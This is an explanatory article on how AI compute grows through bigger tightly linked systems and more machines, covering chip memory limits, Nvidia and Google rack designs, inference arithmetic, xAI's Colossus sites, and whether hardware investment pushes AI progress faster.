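# Vertical and horizontal scaling of AI compute and the pressure for faster progress

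## What scaling AI compute up and out means

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Developers can increase it through vertical or horizontal scaling. Vertical scaling, which engineers call "scale-up", makes one tightly connected system more powerful through faster chips, more memory or more chips that work as one machine. Horizontal scaling adds more systems and divides the work among them. Engineers call it "scale-out" when the systems are at one site and "scale-across" when they are at several.

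Companies have been scaling both up and out quickly. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on chips, data centres and models. The cost of training has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. This spending raises the question of whether investing so much in hardware pushes companies to develop AI faster than they otherwise would.

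### What a chip does

A neural network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. Training sets some of those numbers, called weights, which determine how the model answers. An AI chip, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend, has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these calculations at the same time. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of the 2023 boom, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Analysts also measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

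Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to what a chip can do. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on hardware and AI forecasting, traces performance to three components: logic, memory and the links between chips. For example, a model might have 60 billion weights of one byte each and run on a chip that does 10^15 FLOP per second and reads 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one) for one user, the chip has to read all 60 billion bytes, which takes 20 milliseconds. It does about two operations with each weight, which takes only 0.12 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by answering many users at once, using each reading of the weights for all of them. But the memory then also has to hold every user's conversation, and it fills up.

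Faster arithmetic makes the imbalance worse if memory lags behind, as it did for years. Engineers call this problem the memory wall. According to an Epoch AI hardware study that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the arithmetic speed of AI hardware doubled about every 2.3 years, while its memory speed doubled about every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic gets about 20 times faster in a decade and memory a little over 5 times faster.

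Links between chips matter because large models do not fit on one chip. A trillion weights at one byte each would fill the memory of more than twelve H100s, which have to pass intermediate results to one another many times for every token. Ordinary server connections are too slow for this, so chip makers build their own. The H100's version of Nvidia's NVLink carries seven times as much data per second as PCIe 5.0, the usual connection inside a server.

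A count of H100-equivalents based on arithmetic misses all of this. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also includes memory and links. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold by this index, compared with 2.6-fold by raw arithmetic.

### Training, research and inference

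Developers use compute for training, research and inference. Training, in the narrow sense, is the final run that produces a model. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer's software adjusts it based on how well it did. Research covers the experiments before that run and, increasingly, the AI agents that help design them. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. These categories overlap, since running an AI agent to do research is also inference.

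Final training runs use a smaller share of AI companies' compute than the attention they get suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. In 2024, R&D had the larger share, and most of the R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A company can therefore double its compute without enlarging its largest training run.

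### Bigger machines and more machines

The distinction between vertical and horizontal scaling is older than the AI boom. A business whose database has become too slow can scale vertically by buying a bigger server, or horizontally by spreading the database over several servers. Buying a bigger server is simple because the software doesn't have to change, but it stops being an option once the business has the biggest server on the market. Adding servers avoids that limit, but someone has to divide the work among them, and some work is hard to divide well.

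In an AI data centre, scaling up and scaling out differ in how the chips communicate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Scale Up, Scale Out Get a New Partner* describes a scale-up system, or domain, as a group of chips that share one memory space, so that each can read data in another's memory almost as if it were its own. Engineers design the links within a domain for low latency, or short delays, and Gilad Shainer of Nvidia says they need ten times the bandwidth of a scale-out network. Chips in different domains send packets over a scale-out network, where the main concern is jitter, or variation in the delay. If thousands of chips need a result before they can continue and one packet is lost, they all wait until the network resends it. Gordon Allan of Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, compares scaling up to hiring one person with a better brain, and scaling out to putting ten people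 in a room.

The line between vertical and horizontal scaling has moved. In the H100 generation, a scale-up domain was usually one server with eight chips. By 2025 it could be a whole rack of up to 72 GPUs, according to the networking company DriveNets, and Marvell's *Scaling AI Infrastructure* allows for a row of racks. Joining 72 chips into one domain counts as vertical scaling, even though it adds chips, because the result behaves almost like a single machine. Maurice Steinman of the optical-chip company Lightelligence told Semiconductor Engineering that Chinese operators need wider scale-up domains for the same performance because their individual chips are weaker. He had heard of something similar in Japan, where the power available to each rack is the constraint.

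Vertical and horizontal scaling both have physical limits. Very fast links work only over short distances, so the chips in a scale-up domain must be packed closely, which makes it harder to supply power and remove heat. Horizontal scaling relieves the crowding until the site reaches its own limits. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* gives power, cooling and space as the reasons to link separate data centres, though the company sells the equipment for doing so.

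### The arithmetic of a training run

Four quantities determine how much compute a training run uses:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds**

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that peak. The training run uses 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about seventeen times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

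Doubling the number of chips and doubling the speed of each chip run into different limits, although both double the theoretical compute. Most large runs use synchronous training, in which every chip works through its own share of the examples and then all of them exchange results before the next step begins. If a step consists of 9 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of exchange, doubling the number of chips cuts the arithmetic to 4.5 seconds, but the exchange still takes at least 1 second, so the run goes at most about 1.8 times as fast. With four times the chips, it goes at most about 3.1 times as fast. The developer could instead give every chip as much work as before and process more examples per step, but beyond some point the extra examples add little to what the model learns.

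Failures also become more frequent as chips are added. If a chip fails on average once in ten years, a single server will rarely have a failure, but a cluster of 100,000 chips will have one about every 53 minutes. Each failure can halt a synchronous run until engineers or their software replace the chip and restart from a saved copy.

Doubling the speed of each chip avoids the extra breakdowns and data exchange that come with using more chips. But if only the arithmetic gets faster, the step in the example still takes 5.5 seconds because the links are no quicker. Faster arithmetic also brings each chip closer to the memory wall, whereas doubling the number of chips doubles the memory too. Vertical scaling achieves its full benefit only when arithmetic, memory and links improve together, which is why it depends so heavily on a few chip designers. A company with enough money and electricity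 can order twice as many chips, but it has to wait for those designers to produce one twice as fast as the best on sale.

### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI has estimated how much each factor contributed since 2018. It took models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and fitted an exponential trend to each factor separately. It repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

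| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× measured directly. The gap comes from missing data, since developers published the chip type for some models and the training time for others. For the models with all three figures, the combined trend is 4.27× a year, which agrees with the direct measurement. Epoch AI left out the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, for which it had figures from only 22 models. Those figures suggested a rise of about 1.1× a year.

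Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the growth among them is by their logarithms. More chips then account for about 40% of the growth, longer training for a third, and faster chips for a little over a quarter. These categories do not quite match horizontal and vertical scaling, so the larger share for more chips does not mean that horizontal scaling contributed more. Epoch AI counted a chip inside a tightly linked rack the same as one on a slower network, so some of the growth attributed to more chips is vertical scaling. The breakdown also leaves out improvements in memory and links.

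Longer training runs cannot keep adding to compute growth. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a very long run risks being overtaken by one that starts later with better ones. Epoch AI puts the sensible limit at about nine months and expected leading developers to reach it around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If training time stopped growing and chip speed kept improving at its old rate, the number of chips in a run would have to grow about threefold a year, rather than 1.7-fold, to sustain the historical rate of compute growth, so most of that growth would come from horizontal scaling.

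The fivefold figure on Epoch AI's dashboard dates from November 2026, but it is an average since 2020 and does not mean that growth has sped up from 4.2×. It covers only language models, and Epoch AI had already found growth of 5.0× a year for the largest of those up to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 3.1× to 7.3×. Evidence from the past two years suggests slower growth. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the fivefold trend had continued, somebody should by then have trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Such a model may exist, since developers now keep most of these figures secret.

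*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Once training runs stop getting longer, the computing power used in a run can grow faster than that of the world's stock of AI chips only if the run uses a larger share of the stock.

### What more compute buys

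Developers were willing to pay for all this because the results were unusually predictable. A scaling law relates the compute in a training run to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In its simplest form:

**L(C) = E + A / C^α**

Here L is the loss, C the training compute, and E a floor that no amount of compute removes. Researchers find A and α by fitting the curve to a series of smaller runs, then extend the curve to estimate what a much larger run would achieve. Each time compute grows by the same factor, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of that part, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. Returns diminish steeply, but predictably enough for a company to plan a data centre around them.

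Loss is an imperfect measure of usefulness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude developer Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Compute has also become a less reliable guide to ability. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and Epoch AI considers it a reasonable proxy for ability at that time. Later methods, such as training one model on another's output, improve ability in ways that the usual compute count often leaves out. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach any given loss, and it is now disputed how much progress still comes from larger training runs.

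### How investment could press for speed

Pressure here means any effect of investment in compute that makes faster AI progress cheaper, or slower progress more costly, for those who hold or want the compute. Rising investment alone does not show such pressure, because expecting rapid progress can itself lead a company to buy a lot of chips. To count as pressure, the investment has to change what the company does next, which it could do through three channels.

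A developer with more chips can run more and larger experiments, and it keeps that option even if it decides to hold back. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss this as an "overhang" in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If AI companies agreed to move compute out of research that makes models more capable, they could later move it back, and progress would spike. In a related proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting such research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway in which AI improves AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough, and it depends on how much research compute affects the speed of research, which is itself in doubt.

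Spending commitments work differently, because developers owe the money whether or not their models improve. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Chip owners also lose money by waiting. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023, so a buyer who waits a year gets the same capacity for about a third less, and a chip left idle for that year loses much of its value. Owners therefore have a strong reason to keep chips busy, but this need not lead to faster progress, because a developer can also earn its return by selling access to existing models. Demand for that access appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The pressure to build better models is strongest where customers would otherwise switch to a rival's.

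The remaining source of pressure is rivalry. When one company buys more compute, it becomes riskier for the others not to. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders cannot confidently say which had more, and such a close race gives both a reason to keep buying. But these companies also do business with one another. SpaceX built some of the world's largest data centres to train its own models, and now rents part of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

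## Rack-sized computers from Nvidia and Google

Nvidia sold most of its H100s in servers of eight chips. In 2024 it introduced the GB200 NVL72, a refrigerator-sized rack in which 72 chips work as one machine, and it has released a new version every year since. Google's TPUs instead form pods of hundreds or thousands of chips, with fewer connections between them.

In an Nvidia rack, more than 5,000 copper cables connect the chips to a set of switches, so any two chips can communicate without going through a third. Shainer's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* puts the combined speed of these links at 130 terabytes (TB) per second. This figure counts traffic in both directions, so each chip can send about 0.9 TB per second, nine times what its connection to the network outside the rack can carry.

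Chips in TPU pods connect directly to each other rather than through central switches. Each chip in Google's Ironwood generation has links to six neighbours, and a message to a distant chip has to pass through others on the way. This allows much larger domains but slows exchanges in which every chip sends data to every other. According to Suleyman (2026) in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Microsoft's Maia 200 chips form a scale-up network of 6,144. Huawei also joins large numbers of its weaker chips.

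The table compares the generations. The memory figures for the GB200 and GB300 racks come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), and the other figures come from the makers' specifications. Link speeds count both directions.

| System | Year | Chips per domain | Memory per domain | Link speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2022 | 8 | 0.64 TB | 0.9 TB/s |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 13.4 TB | 1.8 TB/s |
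| GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1.8 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 3.6 TB/s |
| Google Trillium pod | 2024 | 256 | 8.2 TB | 0.8 TB/s |
| Google Ironwood pod | 2025 | 256 to 9,216 | 49 to 1,770 TB | 1.2 TB/s |

Nvidia does not improve every part of the machine every year. The GB300 rack has 50% more memory than the GB200 and does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster, but it reads its memory at the same 576 TB per second. Vera Rubin has no more memory than the GB300 but reads it at about 1,580 TB per second.

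Power draw has risen too. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, puts an NVL72 rack at 120 kilowatts, as much as roughly 100 homes, and the GB300 version needs about 140. Nvidia has announced a Rubin Ultra rack for 2027 with 144 chips, about 150 TB of memory and a power draw of 600 kilowatts. A full Ironwood pod draws nearly 10 megawatts, but that is spread over many racks.

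### How a model produces a token

A model answers a request in two stages, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the chips process the whole request at once. Software splits the text into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers, which passes through the model's layers, often 60 or more. In every layer, the chips also calculate a "key" and a "value" for each token and store them in the KV cache to use when processing later tokens. Each time the chips read a layer's weights, they use them for thousands of tokens, so they spend most of this stage on arithmetic.

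Decoding produces the answer one token at a time:

1. The chips feed the numbers for the latest token into the first layer.
2. The layer compares them with the keys in the cache and mixes in the values of the earlier tokens that match best. Engineers call this attention.
3. The layer multiplies the result by its large tables of weights and passes it on to the next layer.
4. After the last layer, the model has a score for every token it knows. Software picks one, adds it to the text and goes back to the first step.

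The chips can't start on the next token early, because it depends on the previous one. They also can't keep all the weights in cache between tokens, because the H100's processor has about 50 megabytes of cache, while a large model has hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Each layer's weights are displaced by those of later layers, so the chips have to fetch everything from memory again for the next token.

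Epoch AI calculated how long Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights of half a byte each, takes to run on a GB200 rack. Reading the 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds and happens once per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens needs 868 milliseconds of reading, whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds. Each user adds about half a millisecond for reading that user's cache. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the rack's total output rises until about 870 people are using it at once, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With requests of 25,000 tokens, it reaches that limit at 130 users.

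Real machines fall well short of this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated memory speed. That figure also reflects the time the chips spend passing data to one another.

Memory speed matters more as models generate more text. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip designed around memory, points to reasoning models, which produce long outputs and do little arithmetic for each byte they read. Joining more chips in one domain is a way around the memory wall, because 72 chips can read 72 parts of a model at the same time.

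### Splitting a model across chips

Tensor parallelism cuts each table of weights into pieces and gives every chip one piece. With eight chips, each reads an eighth of the table, which takes an eighth of the time. But each chip then has only part of the layer's result, so the chips have to add their parts together and share the total before the next layer can begin. This exchange is called an all-reduce. The usual scheme needs two per layer, or 120 per token in a model with 60 layers. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, they add 1.2 milliseconds to every token. At 100 microseconds, on a slower network, they add 12 milliseconds, many times longer than the rack needs to read Kimi's weights. Operators therefore try to keep tensor parallelism inside one scale-up domain.

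Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest open models. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. This greatly reduces the weights that must be read for a single user, but the reduction is much smaller when many users are served together. If a layer has 256 experts and the router sends each token to 8 of them, spread evenly, 100 tokens will together use about 96% of the experts.

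With expert parallelism, each chip holds different experts and applies them to tokens from every user in the domain. In a wider domain, each chip has fewer weights to read, and each read serves more users. This requires an all-to-all exchange in every layer, in which chips send tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and then get the results back. If one expert receives many more tokens than the others, all the other chips can have to wait for its chip to finish.

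*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) benchmarked racks and servers that use this method. A summary of the results on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, attributes much of the racks' lead to expert parallelism across all 72 chips. The lead shrinks when a rack gives very fast answers to a few users, because the work then stays on eight chips or fewer. *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* (Jung, 2025) says that traffic between chips often dominates the running time of large systems. Jung's company, Panmnesia, develops technology for this problem, so Jung has a commercial interest in the claim, but the all-reduce arithmetic above also supports it.

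A larger domain can hold a large model and leave more room for its users' caches. A model with 5 trillion one-byte weights needs 5 terabytes. An eight-chip H100 server has only 640 gigabytes, so the model takes up eight servers, with 120 gigabytes left over for all its users' caches. If those caches were as compact as Kimi's, at about 35 kilobytes per token, a 128,000-token coding session would need 4.5 gigabytes, and the eight servers could hold 26 sessions. A GB200 rack could hold the same model and nearly 1,900 sessions, and a GB300 rack about 3,500.

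The H100 operator could add servers to make room for more sessions. But with the experts spread evenly over eight servers, seven-eighths of the traffic between tokens and experts already has to cross the slower network between servers.

### Does memory decide how large models get?

Vladimir Nesov, an independent writer on AI hardware, argued in late 2025 that the memory of the scale-up domain sets a practical limit on model size. Each amount of pretraining compute has an optimal model size. Nesov estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the largest kind in 2024, suits a model that uses about 1 trillion weights for each token. At a ratio of eight total weights to each one in use, which is common in mixture-of-experts models, the model would have about 8 trillion weights in total. The clusters of 2026 would suit about 30 trillion.

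A developer can train a model of that size on older machines, but serving it to millions of people is expensive until there are enough machines whose domains have memory for the model and roughly as much again for caches. Reinforcement learning faces the same limit, because the model must generate its attempts at each task token by token before software can grade them. On Nesov's account, larger models therefore arrive when a new generation of hardware is available in large numbers, often a year or two after the first deliveries.

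Nesov inferred from this that Google and Anthropic could already serve models with several trillion weights in late 2025, on Trillium pods and on Amazon's Trainium 2 systems with 6 TB per domain. He expected OpenAI, which relied on Nvidia, to catch up during 2026 as the new racks filled its data centres. It would then fall behind again, because Ironwood would make models with tens of trillions of weights practical around the end of 2026, while Rubin Ultra would not exist in sufficient numbers until 2028 or 2029.

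Testing this is hard because the leading companies mostly keep the sizes of their models secret. Elon Musk, however, has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion weights and that the planned Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion and the Kimi K2 series at 1 trillion. Kimi K3, also open, has 2.8 trillion. Models are growing, but none of these comes near 30 trillion.

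Nvidia's own tests provide some of the best evidence for the underlying mechanism. Nvidia reports that, on the same agent workload, a GB300 rack produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an eight-chip H200 server when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. At half a byte per weight, DeepSeek's model needs 0.8 TB and fits in the H200 server's 1.1 TB of memory, but Kimi K3 needs 1.4 TB and does not. A jump at that point would follow from Nesov's argument. However, these are best-case figures from the seller, and the two models differ in more than size.

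Extra memory also seems to help little when a model already fits without it. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 10% more to run on Nvidia's B300 than on the B200 at one common speed, even though the B300 has 50% more memory.

A domain's memory affects the cost of running a model but doesn't set a sharp limit on the model's size. DeepSeek served its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, on groups of 320 GPUs spread over 40 servers, so good engineering can make expert parallelism work across domains. Nesov accepts that a model can span several domains, and expects serious trouble only when the model is much larger than one domain.

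Storing weights at lower precision weakens the forecasts further. At half a byte per weight, a model with 30 trillion weights needs 15 TB and fits in a single GB300 rack, with more than 5 TB to spare. Two racks would leave ample room for caches. If developers can train and serve their largest models at that precision without losing much quality, Nvidia's customers don't need to wait for Rubin Ultra.

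Cost may also explain why companies have held back on model size. A model that uses more weights per token costs more to run on any hardware, and when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, reinforcement learning on smaller models offered a cheaper way to improve. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as very large and expensive to run, and withdrew it from developers within five months of release, though it kept the model available to its highest-paying subscribers. Nesov thinks the model came out before the hardware it needed. Domain memory probably did affect what companies could afford to sell, but the public record does not show that it determined when they released larger models.

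### Capacity for agents

AI agents place heavy demands on these machines because they work through long sessions, and their caches grow with every file they read and every command they run. In November 2026, Li compared the year's growth in agent capacity (4.6-fold) with the growth in raw compute (2.6-fold). The agent capacity figure was based on chip sales and the index that also covers memory and links, while the raw compute figure was based on 8-bit arithmetic alone. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) explains that the index expresses performance in GB300 equivalents.

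Dividing one figure by the other shows that each unit of arithmetic could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. On a logarithmic scale, raw arithmetic accounts for a little over 60% of the growth, and the factors the index adds account for the rest. Vertical scaling therefore contributed a good deal that a count of FLOP would miss, although the headline figures do not separate the effects of faster memory and better links. The estimate also describes the chips' capacity for agent work, and companies may have used them for something else.

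The number of AI chips and the power of each chip often increase together. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, while the total computing power shipped doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

A rack's performance can't be described with a single number, because serving more requests at once raises total output but slows the response to each user. Nexithon Technologies cites tests of Vera Rubin NVL72 from November 2026. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, but each user got about 32 per second, and one request in ten waited more than 9 seconds for its first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, and the total fell to 804.

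### What a new rack every year does to competitors

This trade-off explains why estimates of the gain from upgrading differ so widely. Nvidia claimed that the GB300 produces 45% more output than the GB200 on the model DeepSeek R1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia claims software and hardware upgrades allow Blackwell Ultra GB300 to dominate*, and has up to 1.5 times lower cost per token on long requests, according to DataCenterNews. For the next upgrade, to Vera Rubin, Nvidia reports up to 30 times the output per megawatt. That figure applies at 160 tokens per second for each user, a speed the older rack can reach only by losing most of its total output. The gain should be far smaller for companies whose customers accept slower responses.

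Companies still using chips from 2022 to 2024 face a large performance gap. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 performed 20 times as well as the H200's generation on a benchmark of how many agents a system can run at once, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. NVIDIA gives that figure as a maximum, measured per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiWiki reports that in SemiAnalysis's tests, Nvidia's 72-chip racks produced between 9.7 and 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation, depending on the speed each user wanted.

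Suppose a company spends $5 to produce a million tokens on old servers, and a rival with new racks spends 50 cents. If competition pushes the price down to $2, the rival still makes $1.50, while the company loses $3. The company may keep running the old servers, since it has already paid for them and the $2 may well cover electricity and upkeep. But if its site cannot get more power, replacing them with new racks would let it produce many times as many tokens with the same power, provided it can raise the money.

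A developer with higher computing costs than its competitors can also fall behind on models. Reinforcement learning and research agents both consist largely of producing tokens, so a developer with new racks can run more training and more experiments for the same money. A laboratory that skips a generation of racks pays more to serve its current model and to develop the next one, so a yearly product cycle could add to the pressure for faster AI progress.

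A shortage of capacity weakens the price pressure to upgrade. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. If demand exceeds supply, the owner of old servers can charge enough to keep them running, and mainly loses the sale of the extra tokens that newer servers would have produced.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared posted prices for more than 3,000 models and found that the price of a given quality of model was falling by about half each year. But the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Buyers were spending the savings on more computation per task, which gives chip makers a market for their next racks.

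## Colossus and the growth of single sites

Better racks make each machine more powerful, but training a larger model also takes more machines, and they are simplest to run together on one site. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, built two such sites unusually fast in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 opened in 2024 with 100,000 chips. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had nearly fifteen times as much computing power.

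### How SpaceXAI built the two sites

Builders began converting a former Electrolux factory for xAI in April 2024, and 100,000 H100s were running there by early September, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) puts the construction time at 122 days. xAI had heard that it would take 24 months, according to the company's *Our gigafactory*. The existing building saved time, as did mobile gas generators, which let xAI start without waiting for a full grid connection.

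The table shows how the two sites grew. IT power is the power available to chips and other computing equipment, excluding power for cooling. The figures up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and its page on the first site, and the November figures come from its data centre database.

| Date | Site | Chips on site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
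| Sept 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3bn |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 150,000 H100, 50,000 H200 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5bn |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | the same plus 30,000 GB200 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9bn |
| Oct 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1bn |
| Apr 2026 | Colossus 2 | the same plus 110,000 GB300 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6bn |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | the same plus 220,000 GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8bn |
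| Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | no count available | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | no estimate |

Both sites cost about $38 million per megawatt. But the newer chips do more computation per megawatt, so the cost per H100-equivalent fell from about $47,000 at Colossus 1 to $32,000 at Colossus 2.

Epoch AI estimates most sites' capacity from permits, company filings and satellite images of cooling equipment. For the largest sites, it expects its compute estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure 80% of the time. Outsiders can use such estimates to check companies' announcements. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI's satellite image suggested it had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

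### The record for one site

Colossus 1 held the record for computing power until June 2025, when Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft's Atlanta site and Meta's Prometheus also held the record, and Prometheus had raised it to 760,000 by May 2026. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to ten such records and found growth of 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months. When it randomly varied the data to reflect uncertainty, 90% of the results fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year.

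On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and that no site would be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Its later timeline has Colossus 2 reaching that size by 15 June. Very large sites take so long to build that Epoch AI can identify most of the candidates well in advance, and it saw none due to pass Colossus 2 before October 2027. From then, it expected three sites to do so in quick succession: Google DeepMind's Goodnight site with 2.0 million, QTS Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million.

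The record has kept rising because Colossus 2 itself kept growing. Extending the 3.3× trend to the end of November 2026 gives about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what the site had. Epoch AI projects 1.82 million for February 2027, when the trend would give about 1.9 million. Any plateau will probably come after that. By October 2027 the trend would reach nearly 4 million, about twice what Goodnight should have.

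SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, might fill the gap itself. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that 3.6 gigawatts are under construction for the company, which hopes to reach about 13 gigawatts in 2027. That capacity is spread over several sites, so it could add a lot of compute without setting a new record for a single site.

### How much of the growth was size

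The record for power grew more slowly than the record for compute. Epoch AI found that it rose from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 in June 2026, or 2.3× a year, doubling every ten months. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the improvement in compute per watt:

**3.3 (compute) = 2.3 (power) × 1.43 (compute per watt)**

On a logarithmic scale, larger sites account for about 70% of the growth and more efficient chips for 30%. If power stands for horizontal scaling and efficiency for vertical scaling, single sites grew mostly through horizontal scaling.

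This calculation treats the two records as if they described the same sites, but New Carlisle's Trainium chips deliver only about two-thirds as much compute per watt as the chips at Colossus 2, so a site can lead in power without leading in compute. It also uses the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory and networking. The growth rates are uncertain too, since the power trend is based on only six records. If compute grew 2.3× a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, efficiency would not have improved.

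Between September 2024 and June 2026, the record for compute at a single site rose 11-fold, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 to 1.1 million at Colossus 2. Power rose 6.8-fold, so compute per watt improved about 1.3× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate of 1.34× a year for leading systems from 2019 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in power accounts for about 80% of the growth in compute between the two Colossus sites.

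Vertical scaling accounts for a larger share of the growth when scale is measured in chips instead of watts, because each newer chip also draws more power. The number of chips rose 4.4-fold and the compute per chip 2.5-fold, so more chips account for about 60% of the growth. Pilz and colleagues found an even split for the earlier period, when the number of chips and the performance of each both grew 1.6× a year.

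Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 chips in servers of eight, or 12,500 scale-up domains. If all the chips at Colossus 2 are in racks of 72, it had about 6,100 domains in June 2026, half as many as Colossus 1 at opening, with eleven times the compute. Horizontal scaling accounted for most of the construction work and the power bill, but for the software running on the chips, the growth was vertical.

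More efficient chips should contribute more to growth in the next few years. Hyperion's projected power is only 9% above what Colossus 2 should have in February 2027, but its projected compute is about twice as high. If both projections hold, chip efficiency will account for nearly all of the increase in compute.

### What makes one huge training run hard

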